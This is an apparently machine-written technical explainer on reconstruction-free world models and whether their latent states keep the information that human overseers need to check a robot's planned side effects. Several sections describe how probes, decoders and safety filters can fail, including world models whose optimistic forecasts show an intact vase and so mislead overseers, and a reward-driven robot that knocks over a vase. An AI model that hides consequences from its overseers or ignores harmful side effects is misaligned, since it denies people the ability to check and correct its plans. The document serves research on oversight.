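# Distractor robustness and human inspection in reconstruction-free world models

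## Control from images and human checks on plans

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an agent's actions. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to simulate a course of action before carrying it out. When the agent's input is a camera image, a neural network called an encoder usually turns the image into a much smaller vector of numbers, the latent state, and the world model predicts how that state will change.

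A reconstruction-based world model learns to redraw the camera image from its latent state, while a reconstruction-free model learns without any penalty on redrawn pixels. Reconstruction-free models often score higher on control tasks with an unrelated video playing in the background, because their latent states can leave the video out. But the predicted outcome of a plan exists only as a series of these latent states, so an omission that helps the agent could hide something from a person who wants to check what it is about to do.

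### Planning with predicted latent states

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a room. A vase stands on the shortest route, and a television is playing against the far wall. The reward, a number the robot receives at each step as a measure of progress, depends only on delivery. The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which points out that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path.

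At each time t, the robot receives an image oₜ and chooses an action aₜ. In slightly simplified notation from *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), an encoder E maps the image to a latent state zₜ = E(oₜ), and a predictor h gives the next latent state, ẑₜ₊₁ = h(zₜ, aₜ), where the hat marks a prediction. Feeding ẑₜ₊₁ back into h with a second action gives ẑₜ₊₂, and so on to the end of the plan, so only the first step needs a camera image. A reward predictor r̂ then assigns a number to each predicted state, and the score of an H-step plan is the sum r̂(ẑₜ₊₁) + … + r̂(ẑₜ₊ₕ).

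The planner searches for a sequence of actions that scores well. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) use a common search procedure called the cross-entropy method. Their planner draws 256 candidate sequences of 32 actions each, keeps the 32 with the highest predicted reward, and draws new candidates resembling those, for four rounds in all. The agent executes the first 16 actions of the result, takes in a new image and plans again. Other systems replan after every action, including the one in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026). That system uses a picture of the desired outcome instead of a reward, and scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the encoded goal picture.

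Some agents do not search when they act. Dreamer, introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), trains a policy (a rule that maps states to actions) on trajectories predicted in latent space and then follows that policy. An overseer can still get a forecast from such an agent by running the policy forward inside the world model, so "plan" here applies to both kinds of agent.

A distractor is a part of the image that changes without affecting the reward, such as the picture on a television. If part of the latent state describes the television picture, it can interfere with the planner's search. Jha and colleagues describe the general problem as having to compare predicted futures that differ in ways unrelated to the task. For example, a goal picture includes whatever was on the screen when it was taken, so a plan that puts the parcel in exactly the right place still scores lower because the programme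 has moved on.

### What an overseer can look at

An overseer is a person, or a tool acting for one, who checks the predicted consequences of a plan. Robot operators already do something similar. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), operators watch an animated, transparent figure of the robot carry out the planned motion and look for collisions before they let the real robot move.

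A camera image shows the overseer that a vase is standing now, but the overseer needs a prediction to judge whether it will still be standing after the robot has gone past. With a learned world model, there are three places to look.

One way for an overseer to check a plan is to watch the predicted future as a video, which requires a decoder, a network that turns the world model's latent states back into pictures. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried a version of this with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge or, in a second variant, without touching two red blocks. The contractors first explored the arena for 160 person-hours, and the researchers trained a model on those recordings to predict future frames. Contractors then watched 700 short clips of predicted frames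 and drew a curve under each, which went negative wherever the agent came close to the edge or a block. The researchers trained a reward model on these curves, and the agent used it to plan. In the cliff-edge version, the whole procedure involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The contractors rated clips ahead of time and did not approve each plan before the agent acted, so their task was similar to plan-checking but not the same. Rahtz and colleagues note that people need high-quality predicted video to give meaningful feedback. A contractor could hardly have marked down an approach to a red block if the block was missing from the video.

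People can also inspect frozen latent states with a probe, a small model trained to read one chosen fact from them, such as whether a vase is upright. Probes take little compute and give a clear answer, but someone has to think of the question and collect labelled examples beforehand, whereas a person watching a video may notice a problem that nobody had listed. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, instead of a person to judge the outcomes that a Dreamer-type world model predicts.

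The last place an overseer can look is the predicted reward, which every reward-driven planner already computes, but it is nearly useless for checking whether a plan spares the vase. Suppose delivery is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces that by one per cent. A straight route that topples the vase takes 20 steps and scores 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, while a detour that spares it takes 24 steps and scores about 0.79. An overseer who saw only these two scores would pick the straight route, as the robot does.

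A reconstruction-free model is trained without a decoder. Researchers can fit one afterwards (a post-hoc decoder) without altering the world model, but it can draw only on the latent state. Surveys of the field treat this as a known drawback. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's overview, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), describes latent-space models as "harder to inspect visually" and prone to losing critical details, such as thin obstacles and the contact between gripper and object. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a robotics tutorial, makes a similar criticism of robot policies that receive a latent feature instead of an explicit picture of the future. These are informed judgements about latent-space models in general, including Dreamer, which does reconstruct its images, so they don't establish how much of the drawback comes from dropping reconstruction.

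### Which features can go

A feature of the room is controllable if the agent's actions can change it, and reward-relevant if it affects the task reward, now or later. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the four combinations of these properties with a person opening a curtain to let in sunlight. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) does the same with driving a car. The table shows their examples next to the delivery robot example.

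| | Delivery robot | Opening a curtain | Driving a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, reward-relevant | position of the parcel | the curtain | speed, position and direction |
| Uncontrollable, reward-relevant | a door on the route that opens on a timer | the weather | surrounding vehicles |
| Controllable, reward-irrelevant | whether the vase is standing | a bird that the movement scares off | the choice of music |
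| Uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant | the television picture | a distant plane | remote scenery |

The hard case is damage that doesn't affect the robot's delivery. The vase therefore belongs where the table puts it only if it is light enough to fall without slowing the robot and the spilled water doesn't make the wheels slip. A heavy vase would be an obstacle, and any competent planner would need to represent it because its position would affect delivery.

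An object's place in the table can also change from one task to the next, because whether it is a distractor depends on the reward. In one test in *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated robot has to turn a television green by pushing a button, and the reward depends on how green the screen is, so the television is both controllable and reward-relevant.

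Researchers disagree about whether planning requires features that affect the reward but are outside the agent's control. Wang and colleagues argue that the best plan depends only on features that are both controllable and reward-relevant. Their argument concerns uncontrollable features that only add a term to the reward. If the total reward is X + Y, and Y is the same whatever the agent does, then the plan with the highest X also has the highest total. For example, a sunny day brings in more light, but opening the curtain is the best move in any weather. Liu and colleagues reply that a driver has to adapt to the weather and to other cars, even though the driver controls neither. I think most of this disagreement comes from differing definitions, since the formal model in *Denoised MDPs* counts a feature as uncontrollable only if it has no influence on the controllable ones.

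 The timed door decides whether the parcel gets through, so on either account the robot has to keep track of it.

In the third row, performance and oversight may require different information. Wang and colleagues write that information like the bird "can be safely discarded" because it does not affect the objective, which is correct for control. But Amodei and colleagues had already warned that a reward covering one aspect of the environment implies indifference to all the others, including those people care about. A vase the agent knocks over, for example, is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that its task reward does not count.

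Neither the vase nor the television affects the reward, so sorting features by reward alone gives no basis for keeping one and dropping the other. Sorting them by controllability would separate the two. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which trains without reward data, splits the latent state into a part that actions influence and a part that evolves on its own, and uses only the controllable part for control. By that criterion, the model should keep the vase and drop the television, provided the training data include some falling vases.

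A latent state could therefore, in principle, record the parcel, the door and the vase without recording the television. It is uncertain whether actual training methods can make the robot robust to the television, meaning that it delivers as well when the programme changes, while still letting an overseer recover from the present and predicted latent states whether the vase is standing.

### Three ways a check can fail

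An overseer who gets no useful answer about the vase may be facing any of three problems, and they have different remedies.

A check computed only from the latent state and the proposed action cannot detect a fact that the latent state omits. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) give a short proof in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. If a scene with a vase in the robot's path and a scene without one produce the same latent state, anything computed from that state and the proposed action must be the same for both. The proof concerns safety filters, which are programs that block dangerous actions, but it applies equally to probes and post-hoc decoders because it uses nothing specific to filters. A decoder might still draw a vase if most rooms in its training data had one, but it would draw the same vase for the scene that has no vase.

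Mootz and colleagues also distinguish facts that the encoder drops from facts that never reached the image. A second encoder looking at the same image can recover only the first kind. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a safety filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials when it had both an infrared and an ordinary camera, but failed 85% of the time with the ordinary camera alone. An ordinary camera gives only weak evidence of temperature, so we can infer little from this failure about whether reconstruction-free training discards things that the camera does show.

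A probe can miss a fact that is present in the latent state. The usual probe is linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state, so it can miss a fact that depends on a more complicated combination of them. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their linear probe as giving a lower bound on the information available. A probe that works on fresh examples shows that the latent state carries information about the fact, but when a linear probe fails, the fact may be either missing or mixed with others in a way the probe can't separate. A more flexible probe, or more labelled examples, may settle which.

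On the ordinary camera's view of the wax, the probe was right 87% of the time, but an overseer given only that figure would trust the probe far too much. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was only 63%, and guessing would score 50%. The researchers estimate that the ordinary image removed about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 80% for the infrared image.

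A world model can represent the current situation correctly but fail to predict how a plan will change it. For example, the latent state may correctly record a standing vase, but the predicted states still show it standing after a plan that would knock it over. Kim and colleagues produced a failure of this type with an opaque bottle that was sometimes full of rice. Their probe could identify a spill from camera images almost perfectly once it had happened. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that went on to cause one. A model with an added touch sensor made that mistake only once.

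Besides hidden contents, a plan that leads into situations unlike the training data can also cause false predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a world model that, in such a case, predicts that the robot jumps out of the failure region to a safe position. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that such optimistic predictions also mislead any safety check learned from them. For an overseer this is probably the worst of the three failures, because the decoded video looks complete and shows an intact vase. To test for it, one runs the world model forward from the start of a recording of real events, applies the probe to the predicted states, and compares its answers with what actually happened. If the probe passes on encoded images but fails on predicted states, the fault is in the forecast, and fitting a better decoder will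 not repair it.

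## How the models are trained, with and without image reconstruction

A loss is a number that measures a model's errors, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. Errors that the loss leaves out don't affect training. Training therefore pushes the encoder to record what is on the television screen if the loss measures mistakes in redrawing it, but not if the loss measures only mistakes about deliveries.

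"Reconstruction-free" means only that a model's training loss does not include reconstructing the input image. The rest of the loss varies a great deal, and some of these models learn from the task reward while others are trained without one.

### Dreamer

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets out the loss of DreamerV3. The model's latent state has two parts. The first, mₜ, is a running memory that the model computes from the previous latent state and action, without the current image. The second, zₜ, is a sample from the probability distribution q(zₜ | mₜ, oₜ), which the encoder computes from the memory and the current image oₜ.

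Three networks then use both parts to predict the image, the reward rₜ and a flag cₜ that records whether the episode continues. Their combined error is the prediction loss:

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | mₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | mₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | mₜ, zₜ)

Each p is the probability the model assigned to what actually happened, so each term shrinks as that probability rises. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which reconstruction-free models omit.

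To forecast, the model also needs a way to get zₜ when there is no image yet. A dynamics predictor therefore guesses zₜ from the memory alone, as a distribution p(zₜ | mₜ). The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, gives the size of its error:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | mₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | mₜ) ])

The representation loss, L_rep, uses the same quantity as L_dyn, but it trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict, whereas L_dyn trains the predictor to match the encoder's states. The full loss is L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep, summed over the time steps of a recorded sequence. The "max(1, …)" stops a term from affecting training once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Without it, the encoder could become very predictable by recording very little about the image.

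The decoder learns only from latent states that the encoder computed with access to the image. It can also turn predicted states into images because L_dyn makes them resemble the encoded ones. Hafner and colleagues show this for a maze and a four-legged robot, where the model produces 45 further frames from five images and a list of actions. But the agent never uses the decoder to choose an action. In *Dream to Control*, the decoder only provides a learning signal, so a developer could delete it after training, and an overseer who wants the video would have to ask the developer to keep it.

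### Counting the pixels

The images in *Dream to Control* are 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers per image. The reconstruction loss adds up the errors in all of them, while the reward is a single number.

Suppose the robot fills a tenth of the picture and a moving video fills the rest, which is about 11,060 numbers. The earlier Dreamer versions use squared error for both images and rewards. If each predicted background value is off by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the image loss rises by 11,060 × 0.01, or about 111. Rewards in these tasks also lie between 0 and 1, so a reward prediction adds at most 1 to the loss. Training can therefore lower the total loss far more by making the background slightly sharper than by predicting the reward perfectly.

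A still background has as many pixels as a video frame, but the decoder can learn it once and redraw it every time without information from the latent state. To redraw a video background, the decoder needs information about which frame is showing, and that can only come from the latent state. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a reconstruction-free variant of Dreamer, states more generally that pixel reconstruction forces all information about the observation through the model's hidden state.

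The representation loss has the opposite effect, since it penalises content that the model cannot predict, such as the next shot in a film. But its weight is only 0.1. If recording the frame added 20 nats to the divergence, the penalty would rise by 2, while the decoder's loss would fall by 111. Hafner and colleagues chose this small weight because a strong penalty suits 3D scenes full of unnecessary detail but would erase fine detail in games where single pixels matter.

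The same count also gives the vase more weight than the reward. If the vase covers 40 pixels and the model leaves it out, with an error of 0.3 in each of the 120 values, the loss rises by about 11. That is a tenth of what the blurred background adds, but still more than any reward error adds, even though the vase has nothing to do with the reward.

These figures are invented, but Ma, Wu and colleagues (*HarmonyDream*, 2023) measured the imbalance in DreamerV2 and found the reward loss about two orders of magnitude smaller than the image loss. Their test tasks had a robot arm pulling levers and hammering screws with no background video, so the imbalance does not depend on distractors. When they multiplied the reward loss by 10 or 100, the agents could learn from considerably less experience. In one lever task, the model with the default weights learned a false link between the arm's movements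 and the lever's, and it mispredicted both the motion and the reward. So a reconstruction-based model can be wrong even about the object central to the task, and its decoded video would then mislead an overseer.

Their remedy keeps the decoder and rebalances the loss terms. Each loss L becomes L/σ + ln(1 + σ), where the model learns σ during training. With ln σ in place of ln(1 + σ), the best σ would equal the average loss, and every scaled loss would be the same size on average. A reward loss of 0.01 would then get a weight of 100, which can destabilise training. Adding the 1 reduces that weight to about 9.5.

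Deleting the image term without replacing it has not worked well, even though the reward already identifies what matters. Ma and colleagues found that DreamerV2 then learned worse and less consistently, and reward prediction alone was not enough in *Dream to Control* either. *Dream to Control* suggests that reward prediction should in principle be enough with a large and varied dataset, but that limited data and rare rewards give the model too little to learn from. Reconstruction-free methods therefore usually replace the image term with something else.

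### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) replaced it with a loss on distances between pairs of states. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), appears in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. It builds on the bisimulation metric, a distance between states that counts only differences in present and future reward. Two states are close if, whichever action the agent takes, they pay similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close:

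d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = maxₐ { (1 − c) · |R(sᵢ, a) − R(sⱼ, a)| + c · W₁(P(· | sᵢ, a), P(· | sⱼ, a); d) }

Here R is the reward, P is the distribution over next states, and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions are piles of earth, it is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. The definition of d is recursive because d also measures that distance.

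Finding the maximum over all actions is impractical when the input is an image, so DBC compares states only under the actions its current policy took. An encoder φ turns each observation into a latent state z = φ(s), where s is a short stack of recent images. The encoder's loss, equation 4 in the paper, is:

J(φ) = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂( P̂(· | z̄ᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | z̄ⱼ, aⱼ) ) )²

The first term is the current distance between two latent states, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The second is the gap between the two rewards. In the third, P̂ is a learned dynamics model that predicts the next latent state as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The bars over z mean that training treats these values as fixed, so the encoder has to move the distance towards the target and cannot move the target instead. Zhang and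 colleagues use W₂, a close relative of W₁, because it has a simple formula for Gaussians:

W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖²

where μ is the centre of each distribution and Σ describes its spread. If the spreads are equal, W₂ is just the distance between the two centres.

Two images might show the delivery robot in the same place with different programmes on the television. If the encoder still records some of the screen, their latent states might be 3 apart and the predicted next states 1 apart. The rewards are equal, so with γ = 0.99 the target distance is 0.99 and the loss is (3 − 0.99)², or about 4. Training pulls the two latent states together, which also brings the predicted next states closer and lowers the target. This repeats until the screen makes no difference. If the parcel were nearer its destination in one image, the difference in present or later reward would keep the two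 states apart, but the loss has no comparable term for a fallen vase.

In each training cycle, the agent encodes its current observation, acts, and stores the observation, action, reward and next observation. The program then draws a batch of stored steps and pairs it with a shuffled copy of itself, so that each pair gives the states i and j. It updates the policy, then the encoder with equation 4, and finally the dynamics model, whose loss is the squared difference between the predicted next latent state and the one the encoder produced.

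DBC trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that learns from stored experience which actions lead to high reward, without simulating their consequences. DBC's dynamics model predicts one step ahead, and the agent uses it only to compute the training loss. The trained agent chooses each action by passing the observation through the encoder and the policy, so there is no plan for an overseer to inspect. A researcher could chain the one-step predictions into a longer forecast, but training doesn't test whether they stay accurate beyond the first step. Zhang and colleagues say that their encoder could in principle work with a planner, so results for DBC are relevant to what a planning system might lose.

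### Problems with bisimulation losses

Bisimulation losses have proved hard to train. In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) identify two opposite failures in DBC, one caused by a dynamics model with unbounded predictions and the other by rewards too sparse to distinguish states.

In an embedding explosion, the latent states drift further and further apart. If the dynamics model predicts next states that are more spread out than the current ones, the target distances grow, the encoder spreads the states to match, and the next predictions spread further still. Under a true bisimulation metric with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no two states can be more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 apart. The repair prevents the explosion by confining both encoded and predicted states to a ball of that diameter.

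The other failure is collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same latent state. For deterministic environments, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the average distance between states equals the average reward gap divided by 1 − γ. Before the agent finds any reward, this average gap is zero, so the encoder can satisfy the loss completely while ignoring its input. The agent then cannot tell states apart, which makes the first reward harder to find.

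They propose two fixes for collapse. One gives the agent an extra reward for reaching states that its dynamics model predicted badly, which encourages exploration and creates differences in reward. The other adds an inverse dynamics loss, which trains a network to infer the action from the latent states before and after it. This helps the latent states retain information about what the agent can control, although the network may be able to infer the action from the robot's own movement, without any information about the vase.

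In a pole-balancing task that gave a reward only when the pole was almost exactly upright, DBC failed and the repaired version succeeded. Plain SAC, which has no bisimulation loss, also solved the task until the researchers added irrelevant inputs. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information the agent treats as irrelevant could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations. Their warning is about the agent's decisions, but an overseer would lose the same information.

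A third problem is that the distance based on the current policy compares average rewards, as *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose the policy chooses at random between two actions in each of two states, and one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1. Both averages are ½, so the distance can be zero even if a different action earns the reward in each state. The paper's revised metric instead averages the reward differences over pairs of actions, which gives a gap of ½. It also learns how much weight to put on present reward relative to next states, while earlier methods fix this weight in advance.

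The revision averages over pairs, so under a policy that acts at random it gives a gap of ½ even between a state and itself, and therefore also between two images that differ only in the television picture. This drawback may matter less for DBC than the example suggests, because equation 4 already compares individual stored rewards, not averages.

The most basic doubt is whether the bisimulation term makes these methods work. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) examined five such methods and their public code. In DBC's code, the encoder also learns from SAC's errors and from predicting rewards and its own next latent states, so the bisimulation term is only one of several losses that shape the result. The theory also has gaps. The metric assumes data from the current policy, but the stored data come from older policies, and even an optimal policy does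 not guarantee that the metric ignores distractors.

To separate the effects, Luo and colleagues trained an extra encoder on the bisimulation loss alone while a separate agent collected the data. They scored the encoder with a denoising factor, (N − P)/(N + P), where P is the average latent distance between observations that differ only in the distractor, and N is the average distance between randomly chosen observations. If changing the distractor moves the latent state by 1 and a random change of scene moves it by 3, the score is 0.5. The score is 1 if the encoder ignores distractors completely. The bisimulation loss filtered out some noise, but less than training the encoder to predict its own next latent state did. These tests used lists of numbers with added noise, not images, so the result could differ with video backgrounds.

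Luo and colleagues also found that LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales the latent vector, helps most of the methods. It raised DBC's score from 24 to 343 out of 1,000 on a simulated walking task without images, but didn't improve DBC's score on a task of turning an object with a finger. So when DBC scores badly on a benchmark, it's hard to tell whether the cause is the idea or the training.

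### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss replaces redrawing with recognition. The model receives one true image and several wrong ones, and has to pick out the true one. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, removes Dreamer's decoder and maximises this quantity instead:

J = ln ( exp(uᵀ W e(oₜ₊ₕ)) / Σ_b exp(uᵀ W e(o_b)) )

Here u is the latent state at time t joined to the actions from t to t + h, e(o) is the encoder's description of one image patch, and W is a learned matrix used to score how well the two fit. The sum in the denominator runs over the images b in the training batch. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the image that followed, and Li averages its logarithm over all patches. With 50 candidates, an uninformative latent state would give a probability of 1/50, so J would be about −3.9. If the model gave the correct image a probability of 1, J would be 0.

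Li derives the contrastive loss from the reconstruction term, ln p(oₜ | sₜ), by first subtracting ln p(oₜ), which does not depend on the latent state. The average of the result is the mutual information between image and latent state, or how much one reveals about the other. The contrastive loss gives a lower bound on this mutual information without needing a decoder. The full objective also keeps Dreamer's reward and dynamics terms, so the model still learns from reward. *Dream to Control* had already tried a simpler contrastive version, which matches each latent state to its own image rather than a later one.

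Recognising an image takes less information than reconstructing it, but background video could still help a model identify the right image. Zhang and colleagues object to contrastive losses for this reason, arguing that a model trained only to predict will try to capture everything predictable. Li expects patches of background video to be too inconsistent a clue to be worth recording. Both could be right, depending on how predictable the video is.

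### Self-predictive losses

A self-predictive model (JEPA) learns to predict its own future latent states, so neither its input images nor any wrong answers appear as targets. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe a simple one in *LeWorldModel*. Its prediction loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent state ẑₜ₊₁ and the one the encoder computes from the next image:

L_pred = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

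On its own, this loss has a useless solution in which the encoder gives every image the same latent state and the predictor always outputs that state, making the error zero. Sparse rewards cause the same collapse in DBC, but here it would happen with any data.

LeWorldModel keeps the encoder from giving every input the same latent state by adding a second loss term, SIGReg, which pushes the latent states toward a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. Because this is difficult to test directly for long vectors, SIGReg projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions, tests each projection against a bell curve, and averages the results. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution that matches the target along every direction matches it as a whole. A constant encoder would produce a spike instead of a bell curve and score badly. The full loss is L_pred + λ · SIGReg,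 with λ = 0.1, which leaves one setting to tune, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

The model is trained on recorded images and actions, without rewards. At run time, the system uses the cross-entropy method to plan towards a goal image. The training has no signal for whether the parcel matters more than the television, and whether the model keeps something depends on how predictable and varied it is.

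Self-prediction can also replace the decoder in Dreamer, while the reward term remains. In *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), a network predicts the encoder's output from the memory. Li's comparison model predicts the output of a second encoder, a slow-moving average of the first, and relies on this asymmetry to avoid collapse. R2-Dreamer, one of the systems compared in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), matches each latent state to the encoder's output for the same image. That paper cautions that such variants also differ in their auxiliary networks and the scale of their losses, so a comparison tests each variant as a whole. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists other decoder-free versions of Dreamer, including DreamingV2.

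### Reward and value: MuZero and TD-MPC2

MuZero, a DeepMind system for board games and Atari, has no term for images or for future latent states. It encodes the current position, applies a series of actions in latent space, and after each one predicts three things: the reward, the value (the total reward still to come) and the policy (how likely its own search is to choose each move). The loss adds up the errors over the K steps of the series:

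L = Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ]

MuZero's reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is a sum of observed rewards plus a later value estimate. The policy target records how often the search tried each move. MuZero's model is close to a value-equivalent model, which only has to give correct values for a set of policies. Its latent states can differ from reality in any way that leaves these three predictions intact. *Dream to Control* notes that MuZero needs large amounts of experience, which is consistent with the difficulty of learning from reward alone.

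Ma and colleagues class MuZero and the first version of TD-MPC, a system for continuous control, as models that learn only from reward. The later TD-MPC2 does not fit that description, because its loss includes the squared distance between the predicted next latent state and the encoded one, as well as reward and value errors. This distance term is much like LeWorldModel's prediction loss. Predicting reward and value helps prevent collapse, since neither can be predicted from a constant latent state. TD-MPC2 plans by sampling action sequences and adding up each one's predicted rewards, plus a value estimate for everything after the last step.

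"Reconstruction-free" covers both reward-driven training, as in DBC, MuZero and TD-MPC2, and reward-free training, as in LeWorldModel. Evidence that one kind of model discards information about the vase is not evidence that the other kind does. In the table, "extra tools" means probes and post-hoc decoders.

| System | What the loss uses | Reward in training? | Does it plan? | What an overseer can see without extra tools |
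|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | images, actions, rewards, end-of-episode flags | yes | no search; its policy can run forward in the model | video of predicted states; predicted rewards |
| DBC | pairs of observations with their actions, rewards and next observations | yes | no | the next action and an estimate of its future reward |
| Contrastive World Models | images, wrong images for comparison, actions, rewards | yes | as Dreamer | predicted rewards |
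| LeWorldModel | images and actions | no | yes, towards a goal picture | planned actions; predicted distance from the goal |
| MuZero | images or board positions, actions, rewards, its own search results | yes | yes, by tree search | candidate moves with predicted rewards and values |
| TD-MPC2 | images or sensor readings, actions, rewards | yes | yes, by sampling action sequences | planned actions with predicted rewards and values |

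## Theory: which information each training loss lets a model drop

A model that reconstructs every image perfectly must record whether the vase is standing, because its decoder cannot draw two different images from the same latent state. Without the reconstruction term, the rest of the loss determines what a perfectly trained model must record.

### Two rooms that differ only in the vase

A bisimulation groups states so that, for every action, any two states in the same group give the same reward and have the same probability of leading into each group. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group. The bisimulation metric, whose formula appeared above with DBC, turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, omits the factor 1 − c on the reward gap and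 replaces c with the discount factor γ. The distance between two states is then the maximum, over all actions, of the reward gap plus γ times the distance between the next states. When γ is below 1, a unique distance satisfies this rule, and it is zero exactly when the two states are bisimilar.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) interprets such distances as the outcome of a game. A challenger chooses actions to expose a difference in reward between two states, while an opponent pairs the states' random outcomes to keep that difference small. The distance is the total discounted reward gap that the challenger can force.

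To apply this to the delivery robot, we write each state as a pair (x, v), where x is everything that affects the delivery and v is the vase's condition, standing or broken. We assume that the reward and the next x depend only on the current x and the action. The vase may fall for any reason, including a collision with the robot.

We can group states by x. Two states in the same group give the same reward for every action, because the reward does not depend on v. Each action also has the same probability of leading from either state to the group for any given x′, because the next x does not depend on v. This grouping is therefore a bisimulation, and the distance between (x, standing) and (x, broken) is zero. In the game, the challenger can smash the vase in one room and still never produce a difference in reward.

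The proof doesn't rely on the robot being able to break the vase, so it also holds if v is the picture on the television.

DBC's loss approximates an on-policy version of this metric, which follows the current policy instead of taking the maximum over actions. The two rooms are also at distance zero under that version if the policy acts the same way in both. If an encoder matched either distance exactly, it would give the two rooms identical latent states, and no probe or post-hoc decoder could tell the rooms apart. If the vase is standing in 70% of the situations that share a latent state, the best possible probe always predicts "standing" and is right 70% of the time.

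That 70% is the base rate among situations with the same x. A probe could beat the base rate for the whole dataset by predicting the vase's state from the robot's position, if the vase is usually broken when the robot has taken the straight route. To test whether a latent state records the vase itself, a researcher has to compare scenes that differ only in whether the vase is broken.

### Giving the vase a cost

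Suppose the robot now loses 0.1 at every step while the vase lies broken, and nobody can repair it. As long as the robot leaves the standing vase alone, the rewards in the two rooms differ by 0.1 now and by 0.1 at every later step. With γ = 0.99, the distance satisfies

d = 0.1 + 0.99 · d, so d = 0.1 / 0.01 = 10

This is the largest gap that any choice of actions can produce. With rewards between 0 and 1, no distance can exceed 100, so the vase now accounts for a tenth of the possible range. The version of the metric that multiplies the reward gap by 1 − c would give 0.1 instead of 10, but its limit would also be 1 instead of 100. Without discounting (γ = 1), the distance would be infinite because the penalties would keep adding up forever.

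A one-time penalty has a much weaker effect than a lasting one. If the robot loses 0.1 reward only when the vase falls, rewards in the two rooms differ only at the step when the robot knocks over the standing vase, because both vases are broken afterward. From 20 steps away, the distance is 0.99²⁰ × 0.1, or about 0.08. An exact encoder would still keep the vase because this distance is above zero. But it is less than a hundredth of the distance under the lasting penalty, so an encoder with ordinary training errors could easily drop the vase.

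The vase can also matter without any penalty. Suppose only delivery earns a reward, but in one room shards from a broken vase lie across the straight route and stop the robot's wheels. The next x now depends on v, so the proof fails. In the clear room, driving straight ahead delivers the parcel after 20 steps, for a discounted reward of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The same actions leave the robot in the other room stuck, so the distance between the rooms is at least 0.99²⁰.

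The best plans in the two rooms are much closer in value. The robot facing the shards can take the 24-step detour, which is worth about 0.79. The metric guarantees only that values differ by no more than the distance, and here they differ by 0.03. Castro calls the metric pessimistic because it accounts for every action, including ones no sensible agent would choose.

Even in this case, the encoder needs to record the shards only while they can affect a later reward. If the parcel has arrived and no further reward is possible, all remaining states are bisimilar, whatever the room looks like, and an exact encoder would give them the same latent state. This is awkward for an overseer, who would naturally look for damage at the end of the plan.

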